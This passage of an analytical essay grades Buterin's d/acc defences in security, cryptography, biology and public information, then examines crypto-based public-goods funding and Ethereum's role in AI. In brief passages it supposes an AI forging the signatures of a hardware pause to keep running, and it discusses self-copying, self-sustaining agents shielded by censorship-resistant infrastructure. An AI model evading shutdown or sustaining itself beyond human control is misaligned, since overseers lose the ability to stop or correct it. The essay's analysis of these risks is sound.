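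Buterin's soft pause has the same weakness. An AI that could forge the weekly signatures could keep its own machines running after all three bodies had refused to sign. Hash-based signatures would probably prevent this, but only if manufacturers chose them before building the chips.

The episode is also awkward for the political half of d/acc. Defenders got a warning because the two companies in the lead wanted to give one. Mowshowitz (*AI #197*, 2026) observes that such surprises could be much more frightening if American firms with closed models didn't have a large lead. Buterin would rather spread capabilities widely, but if these models had been open, attackers would have had the same discovery as soon as anyone thought to ask for it.

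But the concentrated version depends on trusting the people who hold the secret. Soghoian relays a Reuters report that the NSA has already halted the labs' AI research on cryptography and wants security clearances and a "first look" at any future findings. The NSA also breaks codes, so it has a reason to keep a useful weakness secret. Buterin wanted to avoid this kind of reliance on "the good guys".

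### Biology

Studies of AI and biological weapons have found quite different results depending on whether people work at a screen or in a laboratory. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) asked difficult practical questions about laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 got 44% of them right, while expert virologists got 22% on questions in their own specialities. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), beginners who could use AI to solve biology problems on a computer were about four times as accurate as those who could use only the internet.

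In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with hands-on laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI while attempting a series of tasks over several weeks. Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the other group. When the researchers pooled the results for individual tasks, their best estimate was that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered it, to 2.6.

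The trial is the most realistic of these studies, and it gives good reason to doubt that an AI model with a high score on a written test can turn a beginner into a competent biologist. But it had so few successes that it could easily have missed an important effect. It also used models from mid-2025, and the best score on the Epoch index has risen by more than 20 points since then. Because the trial tested beginners, it doesn't show how much AI helps people who already have training.

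The defences Buterin recommended have mostly spread slowly, and tests in ordinary buildings have found smaller benefits than he assumed. Far-UVC is ultraviolet light at a wavelength that kills microbes but barely penetrates human skin. In a room-sized chamber, Eadie and colleagues (2022) found that it removed 98% of airborne bacteria within five minutes, even while a machine kept releasing more. In a randomized trial of an older kind of germicidal lamp in four Australian care homes, Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) found about 9% fewer respiratory infections with the lamps on. That difference could have been due to chance, though a secondary analysis found a clearer benefit of about 12%.

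In his reply to *AI 2027*, Buterin assumed that cleaner air could cut transmission 4-fold, or by 75%, far more than the 9% in the care-home trial. The trial doesn't refute his assumption, because the lamps covered only shared areas and residents could still infect one another elsewhere. Far-UVC may also work better than the older lamps. But the trial shows that cleaning the air in some rooms is very different from cleaning the air that people breathe all day.

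Public programs have also had setbacks. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Scientists can redesign mRNA vaccines for a new virus faster than any other kind. The administration also proposed cutting the national wastewater monitoring system's budget from about $125 million a year to $25 million. Most wastewater programs test for a list of known viruses, so they would miss a new one unless they also sequenced everything in the sample, which costs more.

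These losses are worse together than separately, because each defence gives the next one more time to work. If cases double every 5 days and a vaccine takes 100 days, there will be 20 doublings before the first dose, and one case will become about a million. If clean air and tests slow the doubling time to 20 days, there will be only five doublings, and one case will become 32. The faster vaccine is far more useful when the spread has been slowed like this, and it does little if nobody has cleaned the air or noticed the outbreak.

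Screening of DNA orders has a better record, and it resembles software security more than public health. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) described a weakness in the programs that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. The researchers told the software makers privately, and most of them updated their programs before publication. The updated programs caught about 97% of the test cases that worried the researchers most. The defence improved within months because a few companies could install the patch for everyone.

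Attack and defence in biology can't be compared directly, because one is measured by virology test scores and the other by the share of buildings with filtered air. It is simpler to check whether society is ready for a natural virus, which requires no estimate of how much AI helps attackers. If a virus as contagious as Covid appeared tomorrow, it would probably spread through homes, schools and offices about as easily as Covid did in 2020, which means society isn't ready for a designed virus either.

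### Public information

AI can change people's minds, although the effects of a single conversation are moderate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), Americans talked to an AI that argued for one of the candidates before the 2024 presidential election. The version arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of typical television advertisements in earlier elections. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shift was around 10 points.

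*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more effective, a larger gain than came from personalizing its arguments. The methods that made the AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. This suggests that the most persuasive models will be less accurate ones, which would undermine Buterin's hope for a world where truth has the advantage.

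These experiments paid people to talk to an AI. Outside a laboratory, the hard part is getting them to do so at all. If a campaign reached 1% of voters and moved each of them 3.9 points, the average voter would move by 0.04 points. The danger grows as people choose to spend hours with AI assistants, and a one-off study can't measure the effect of that exposure.

The same ability can also weaken false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it using evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. So the technology may not favour either side. Much depends on who sets up the conversation, and people who believe a conspiracy theory rarely ask an AI to argue against it.

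Community Notes works well once a note appears. Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed about 40,000 posts on X and compared those that received notes with a statistical estimate of how they would have spread without them. Reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life. This implies that about three quarters of the reposting happened before the note appeared, since 12 is roughly a quarter of 46.

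Most proposed notes never appear, because they don't win approval from users on both sides. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90% of the notes people had written had not appeared on X. Some of those were wrong or unnecessary, so the figure doesn't measure how much misinformation went uncorrected. Submissions from volunteers also fell to fewer than 60,000 in May 2025, about half as many as in January, according to NBC News. X began to let AI programs propose notes that summer, which should increase the number proposed, but people still have to rate them, and most notes fail at that stage.

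Forecasting improved the most. Better predictions can help people recognise false claims about what a policy or a new disease will do. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, in September 2026. Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in spring 2025, but by 0.26, a statistical tie, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

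This would let anyone with a computer get forecasts about as good as a professional's, and d/acc favours widely shared tools of this kind. Attackers can use it too, for example to predict which rumour will spread. It also isn't clear that people who distrust experts will trust a machine that agrees with the experts.

A shift in opinion, a fall in reposts and a forecasting score are measured in different units, so they can't be compared directly. Nobody has run the experiment that would allow a comparison. In it, an AI would try to mislead people over several months, and only some of them would have notes, forecasts and an assistant that acts in their interest.

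### The verdicts

The verdicts below apply Buterin's standard to defences as of December 2026. Computer security has two verdicts because software that updates automatically has done much better than software that owners must update themselves.

| Domain | Verdict | Reason | Why the measures are hard to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that updates itself | Ahead, narrowly | Makers of important software got the strongest models first, and their fixes reach users quickly | Tests of attack use simulated or already fixed targets |
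| Other software and devices | Behind | Owners take weeks to install fixes, and attackers need days | The studies of patching and of attacks cover different flaws |
| Cryptography | Behind | Sound replacements exist, but most official deadlines are years away | The companies and the government have not said what broke or how badly |
| Biology | Behind | Clean air is rare, and some vaccine and monitoring programs have lost support | Studies measure beginners' success on one side and equipment or infections on the other |
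| Public information | Unknown | AI can mislead people and correct them, and Community Notes usually arrive late | Opinions, reposts and forecasting scores have no common unit |

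## Crypto as community, toolset and source of funding

Many of the defences that are behind schedule have no obvious paying customer. For example, nobody can bill strangers for stopping an outbreak before it reaches them. In the 2025 restatement, Buterin hoped that crypto, meaning blockchains and the people who build and use them, could help pay for such work. He also gave crypto other roles, but wrote that much of d/acc "goes far beyond typical blockchain topics".

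### Crypto's jobs in each text

In the 2023 statement, blockchains and cryptography were mainly defensive tools. Blockchains let people keep money and shared records without trusting a company that could change the rules. Zero-knowledge proofs let people prove one fact about themselves without revealing anything else. For example, a person could use the digital signature in their passport to prove their citizenship without revealing who they are. Hundreds of people at Zuzalu used Zupass, an app based on these proofs, and thousands later used it for tickets at an Ethereum conference. Buterin also wanted digital wallets to explain what a transaction would do before the owner signed it.

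Buterin mentioned in passing that blockchain communities were a good place to test new ways of making decisions. One early test, Carbonvote, weighted each vote by how much ether the voter held, so a few wealthy holders dominated the result.

In 2025, crypto got its own section and five jobs:

- **Values:** D/acc applies crypto's commitment to decentralization and resistance to censorship to other technologies.
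- **Early users:** Crypto communities meet often and like trying new things, so they can test tools that work only on groups, including much of biodefence.
- **Tools:** Blockchains and zero-knowledge proofs are useful for finance, governance, social media and privacy.
- **Shared security work:** Crypto projects need formal verification, secure hardware and voting systems that survive hostile participants, and so does everyone else.
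- **Funding:** Crypto communities can try out new ways to pay for public goods before other people adopt them.

This gives crypto more roles but makes it peripheral to the program. The plan for the 2024 summit in Bangkok, *d/acc Discovery Day*, likewise made "Crypto as Security Technology" one of seven themes. *the d/acc conference was great*, by an attendee, sinclairchen, describes a d/acc conference held about a year after the first essay, where people demonstrated a Covid detector and home-made equipment for producing semiconductors.

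The Ethereum Foundation's warning about the BN254 curve has since made some of the zero-knowledge tools less dependable.

### Why funding became central

Companies often make money by controlling something other people need, such as a patent, a secret recipe or a platform. D/acc asks developers to avoid central points of control, and Buterin admitted that this "inherently frustrates many traditional business models". If a company publishes its vaccine recipe so that any local laboratory can make the vaccine, the company can't charge much more than the laboratories do. Some of the groups Balvi supports have built businesses on open-source work, but Buterin thought other important projects would need continuing help.

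Closed products lead in most d/acc fields, including vaccines and brain-computer interfaces. Buterin thought they made it harder to win public trust because outsiders can't inspect them. He also complained that rivalry between companies distracts people from finishing in time. This complaint is weaker, since the Covid vaccines were proprietary and still came quickly.

The Ethereum Foundation's *Project Odin* (2026) describes how teams on ordinary grants concentrate on their work while they have money, then switch abruptly to fundraising as the grant runs out. A team that spends the last three months of every one-year grant fundraising loses a quarter of its working time.

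Buterin accepted two criticisms of public goods funding. Governments have used public goods to justify heavy-handed central planning, and funders tend to reward projects that sound good or are well connected. He has worked on three methods meant to avoid these faults.

### Quadratic funding

Buterin developed quadratic funding with the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl in 2018. It is the method behind Gitcoin Grants, where a sponsor's pot tops up the gifts that members of the public make to each project. If the gifts to a project are c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the project's total is:

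**total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²**

Suppose 100 people give a project $1 each. The square roots add up to 100, so the total is $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the pot. If one person gives $100 instead, the square root is 10 and the total is $100, so the pot adds nothing.

The formula corrects for donors' tendency to consider only their own benefit. Let S be the sum of the square roots of the donations. If a donor who has given c adds one more dollar, the project's total rises by about S/√c dollars. A self-interested donor therefore keeps giving until the last dollar of the total is worth √c/S dollars to them. Across all donors, these amounts add up to one dollar. So the last dollar spent on the project produces one dollar of benefit, which is the point where spending should stop. The proof requires donors who act independently and a pot large enough to pay every match in full.

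Real matching pools are too small to pay the matches in full, so organisers scale them down. Gitcoin reports that two rounds for Ethereum software in late 2025 had $300,000 of matching money for 78 projects. About 1,286 people gave a total of $36,657. On average, each donor gave $28.50 and directed $233 of matching money.

Quadratic funding creates an incentive to invent donors, because splitting a gift equally among k fake accounts makes the total k times as large. For example, $100 given through ten accounts produces $1,000. The organisers required donors to pass an identity check and matched only gifts above $1, according to *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results*. Gitcoin also used a method that reduces a project's match when its donors tend to support the same projects. In the extreme case, the formula would treat 100 such donors who gave $100 in total as one person giving $100, and the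 project would get no match. This method counters fake accounts, but it also reduces the match for real communities whose members support the same projects.

Bribery needs a different defence, and a separate Gitcoin round for privacy projects used encrypted votes, so a briber couldn't reliably check how the people they paid had voted. Gitcoin's *Reforming ETH Public Goods Funding 2026* warns that without privacy, decisions about public goods become "a bribery market".

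Funding rounds can become popularity contests even when nobody cheats. Buterin wrote that projects had to campaign hard, and that the money went to apps people see every day and not to the obscure software those apps depend on. Organisers also have to decide who may take part, and one quadratic funding round for communities inspired by Zuzalu caused a dispute by excluding some genuine ones.

Public interest seems to be fading as well. *Gitcoin Grants 24* describes an analysis of 5.2 million donation records that found donors were becoming less engaged. Gitcoin closed its Grants Lab business in mid-2025, and a budget request on Goverland, a site for group decisions, called the preceding era one of "overreach".

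### Retroactive funding

Retroactive funding pays for work after people have had a chance to use it, on the theory that it is easier to recognise what was useful than to predict what will be. Its best-known user is Optimism, a network that runs on top of Ethereum. Expert voters appointed by Optimism, called badge holders, review finished work and decide how to divide a fixed number of its tokens. In the third round, which ended in January 2024, 146 badge holders divided 30 million tokens among 501 projects.

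Buterin thought expert voters made a project's popularity matter less and its close personal ties with the voters matter more. The third round came to about 205,000 tokens per badge holder, worth several hundred thousand dollars at the time, so a project had much more to gain by befriending a badge holder than by winning over a Gitcoin donor who directed $233.

The teams also have to pay for the work before anyone rewards them. An investor could advance the money in return for a share of the reward. But if a project costs $1 million and has a 25% chance of impressing the voters, the investor needs a reward of at least $4 million to break even. Biodefence is also harder for voters to judge than software, because they can see that people use a program but may never know that an air filter prevented a pandemic.

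In *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues write that quadratic funding, retroactive funding and a third system based on income from Ethereum deposits have together distributed over $150 million. After six years of experiments, they still regard three questions as open: when money should arrive, whose preferences should count and how to measure the results.

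### How deep funding works

Deep funding is Buterin's attempt to fund the obscure software that donors overlook. He argues that people are bad at judging the value of something in isolation, citing a study in which people were willing to pay roughly $80 to save birds, whether there were 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 of them. Organisers therefore show jurors two projects and ask which contributed more to a particular outcome, and by how much.

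The answers go into a dependency graph, a map of which projects rely on which others. Each link is weighted by the share of credit one project owes another. Each project also has an originality score, the share of credit it deserves for its own work. In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta suggest 0.2 for the Brave browser, which is built from Google's Chromium, and 0.8 for Solidity, a programming language designed to rely on little else.

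*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* gives an example with a pot of $350,000. If go-ethereum, a program for running Ethereum, has a weight of 10%, it receives $35,000. If its originality score is 80%, it keeps $28,000 and the other $7,000 goes to the software it depends on.

One early graph covered about 4,300 projects, far too many for jurors to compare, so AI models fill in every weight. Anyone can submit a model. The jurors answer only a small random sample of the questions, and the organisers then choose the blend of models that best fits the jurors' answers.

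In an invented example with two models and three projects, the only juror says the compiler is twice as valuable as the wallet library.

| Project | Model 1 | Model 2 | Two thirds of model 1, one third of model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | 60% | 40% | 53.3% |
| Wallet library | 20% | 40% | 26.7% |
| Testing tool | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The compiler is three times as valuable as the wallet library under model 1 and equally valuable under model 2. The blend in the last column matches the juror's ratio of two and gives the testing tool 20%, although the juror never looked at that tool. A few human answers can direct money to thousands of projects this way, but nobody would notice if both models were wrong about the testing tool.

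*Distilled Human Judgment*, the organisers' call for models, compares the method to AI alignment because only models that accurately predict people's decisions gain influence. Buterin's slogan was "Open market of AIs as the engine, humans as the steering wheel".

### Deep funding in 2025 and 2026

*Deepfunding Jury Analysis* (kronosapiens, 2025) reports that Buterin provided $200,000 for the first experiment. Gitcoin's *Deep Funding Visual Guide* lists a total of $250,000 in payments, with $170,000 for projects and $80,000 for the people who built models.

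Between December 2024 and March 2025, 51 jurors made 611 comparisons. For pairs that exactly two jurors had judged, kronosapiens found that both chose the same winner 89% of the time for the varied software further down the graph, but only 63% of the time for Ethereum's core projects. Random choices would match 50% of the time.

Suppose every pair has a right answer and jurors make their mistakes independently. An agreement rate of 63% would then mean that each juror is right about 75% of the time and a majority of three would be right about 85% of the time. Adding more jurors would make the majority much more accurate. But this comparison had only 60 pairs of core projects, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 75%.

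Buterin had argued that asking jurors only a few questions would let them think at length about each one. But the median juror spent 2.8 minutes on a pair of core projects, and kronosapiens found little evidence that longer thinking led to better decisions. These times are rough estimates based on the gaps between votes.

Jurors were worse at saying how much better one project was than another. Niemerg reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that the median juror called the better project five times as valuable, while the ratios that best fitted everyone's answers had a median of only 1.8. One juror rated Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing Solidity programs. After the organisers combined that answer with the others, Solidity received roughly a quarter of all the funding, a consequence the juror had no way to see.

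The organisers completed a trial in late 2025 with 45 projects. Drips' *Ethereum Deep Funding* lists the resulting payments and says the data came from 629 comparisons by about 40 jurors. Model builders submitted 30 entries, and the winner's weights determined how donations would be split. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, a contestant called duemelin ignored outside information about the projects and relied on the contest's data and scoring formula. That is a reasonable way to win, but it means the contest rewards skill at predicting the jurors, including their mistakes, more than knowledge of the software.

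#### From a contest to a market

The organisers then moved to a prediction market, in which model builders bet on what the jurors will say. Yeung and colleagues wanted to stop people from submitting many models in the hope that one would win, and to let builders bet only where they had something to add. In a trial market, ten builders received money to trade with. Five made a profit and three made a small loss. The organisers put in about $44,000 to make trading possible and got about $38,000 back.

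The first round to pay out real money through the market has $350,000 for 98 projects and the software they depend on. When the organisers published their update, about 50 people had submitted roughly 500 judgments, and model builders had placed only $1,500 in trades.

With so little trading, the market could be manipulated. In the go-ethereum example, the project would gain $7,000 by pushing its originality score in the market from 80% to 100%. It would do this by buying tokens that later pay out whatever score the jurors choose. If the jurors choose 80%, it loses at most 20 cents per token, so it profits if it needs fewer than 35,000 tokens. The organisers expect other traders to bet against such a project and make the attack too expensive, but this works only if those traders participate. Jurors can also examine suspicious prices and overrule them.

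Jurors turned out to be the scarcest resource. Niemerg built an app called Verdict to make their work easier and launched it publicly in December 2025. Buterin shared the announcement, but only about 20 people completed the process. The best judgments came from sessions where an organiser sat down with a software maintainer, which can't be done for thousands of projects. Niemerg concluded that the main obstacle was motivation, and recommended requiring each project to provide a juror before it could receive money. That would bring in people who know the software, but they would all have a stake in the result.

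Verdict also makes the human check less independent. Jurors see which project in each pair an AI would choose and by how much. Niemerg instructed the AI to depart from a set of precomputed weights less than 10% of the time. Jurors liked the help, especially the AI's descriptions of unfamiliar projects. But if they tend to follow its suggestions, their answers will favour models that resemble it, and humans will have less control than Buterin's slogan implies.

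A committee of three people currently decides which judgments count, and the organisers acknowledge that it has significant power. The organisers planned to make the final payments after Gitcoin's next funding round. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, one contestant expected the outcome to be noisy because there was little public data and jurors didn't always agree.

Deep funding would be harder to use for vaccines or clean air than for software. Programs contain lists of the other software they use, though Niemerg still needed an AI to sort them because so many entries were irrelevant. No such list exists for the papers, methods and failed experiments behind a vaccine.

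The amounts are also small. The $350,000 pot is less than a thousandth of the value of the mRNA vaccine projects that the US government began winding down in 2025. All the older methods together distributed $150 million in six years, about a third of what recipients got from Buterin's Shiba Inu coins. Crypto's largest contribution to d/acc so far therefore came from one man's decision about a joke currency rather than from decentralized funding.

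### Speculators, thieves and early users

That windfall existed because speculators had bid up the price of the joke coin. Such speculators are a problem for Buterin's claim that crypto users share d/acc's values. Fortune (2026) describes a core community that believes passionately in decentralization, alongside many recent arrivals who only want to make money. Similarly, Buterin (2023) argued in an essay a month after the first d/acc statement that high transaction fees had driven away most ordinary uses of Ethereum and left gamblers as the largest group, which changed crypto's culture as well as its reputation.

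Fraud has damaged that reputation further. A commentary in Unchained, a crypto news outlet, discussed Buterin's first d/acc essay alongside Sam Bankman-Fried and Do Kwon. Earlier that month, a jury had convicted Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers of his exchange, FTX. Kwon's TerraUSD, a currency meant to stay at one dollar, had collapsed in 2022 and wiped out about $40 billion. For 2024, the FBI reported $9.3 billion in losses from internet crime cases involving cryptocurrency, around 60 times what the funding methods above had paid out over six years.

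FTX was a central company that asked customers to trust it, which is exactly what Buterin opposes, so its example doesn't undermine his principles. But its customers were crypto users too, and millions of them preferred the convenience of a central company.

Criminals make crypto a better testing ground for computer security, because anyone who finds a serious flaw in a wallet can steal from it at once, so weak designs don't last long. In February 2025, seven weeks after the restatement, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. They had altered the web page Bybit's staff used to approve transfers, so the staff saw a routine payment while signing away control of a wallet. In 2023 Buterin had asked for wallets that explain what people are signing, which would address this weakness, but Bybit still lacked adequate protection of this kind.

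Results from biodefence tests at crypto events are less likely to carry over to everyone else. Attendees at a gathering like Zuzalu have chosen to be there and are often young, well off and fond of gadgets. Their willingness to carry air monitors is weak evidence of whether a school would maintain its filters. A vaccine program that needs the public's trust might also do better without a visible connection to crypto.

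### Ethereum and AI in 2026

In the restatement, crypto's connection to AI was fairly thin. During 2026, Buterin gave Ethereum a much larger part in how people use AI.

On 9 February he replied to a suggestion that he should "work on AGI". *Vitalik's Ethereum x AI Vision* summarizes the post, in which he objected that the phrase implies doing what somebody else would do two months later anyway. He preferred "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration of the arrow", and proposed four directions:

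1. People should be able to use AI privately, either on their own machines or by paying for each request with a zero-knowledge proof, so that the provider can't link one request to the next.
2. AI agents should be able to pay and hire one another through Ethereum, with deposits they lose if they cheat and a way to settle disputes. Otherwise, he argued, only large organisations running all their own agents could coordinate them.
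3. An AI on the user's own device should check programs and transactions before the user relies on them. Cryptographers have long told people to verify everything themselves, but nobody has time to read all that code.
4. AI should extend human judgment so that prediction markets, quadratic funding and similar methods no longer depend so heavily on people's limited attention.

The third direction could have helped Bybit, since a separate program that read the real transaction might have noticed that it didn't match the screen. But the checker must also be secure. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin (2026) described his own attempt at private AI and warned readers not to copy it and assume it was safe. He noted that around the start of the year, AI had moved from chatbots that answer questions to agents that use hundreds of tools to carry out a task.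 Each tool that can read a user's files or send messages gives an attacker another possible way in.

Deep funding, an early test of the fourth direction, has had mixed results. AI made the jurors' task easier and extended their judgments to set weights for thousands of projects, but organisers still struggled to find more than a few dozen suitable jurors.

The second direction is the hardest to reconcile with the 2025 restatement, in which Buterin told developers to avoid highly autonomous agents for now. Ten days after proposing this direction, he criticised a developer known as Sigil, who had announced an AI agent that could earn money, improve itself and copy itself. According to ForkLog, Buterin wrote that Ethereum's purpose "is to liberate us". He said such agents currently produced "slop" and, as AI grew more powerful, would raise the risk of an irreversible outcome that was bad for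 humanity.

Buterin was distinguishing agents that work for people from agents that sustain themselves, which is the same distinction as the one between mecha suits and artificial life. Ethereum can't enforce it, because a payment from somebody's assistant looks the same on the blockchain as one from an agent renting servers for its next copy. An agent that cheats its customers can lose its deposit, but Sigil's agent could pay every bill honestly and still be the self-sustaining kind that Buterin fears.

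In March the Ethereum Foundation adopted a new mandate. Buterin presented Ethereum as a sanctuary technology that would ensure that "no single person, organization or ideology's victory in cyberspace can be total", as quoted in Blockchain Commons' *Sanctuary Exodus*. The mandate requires Ethereum to resist censorship, so that no government or company can cut off a user it dislikes. This would also protect a self-sustaining AI that people wanted to cut off.
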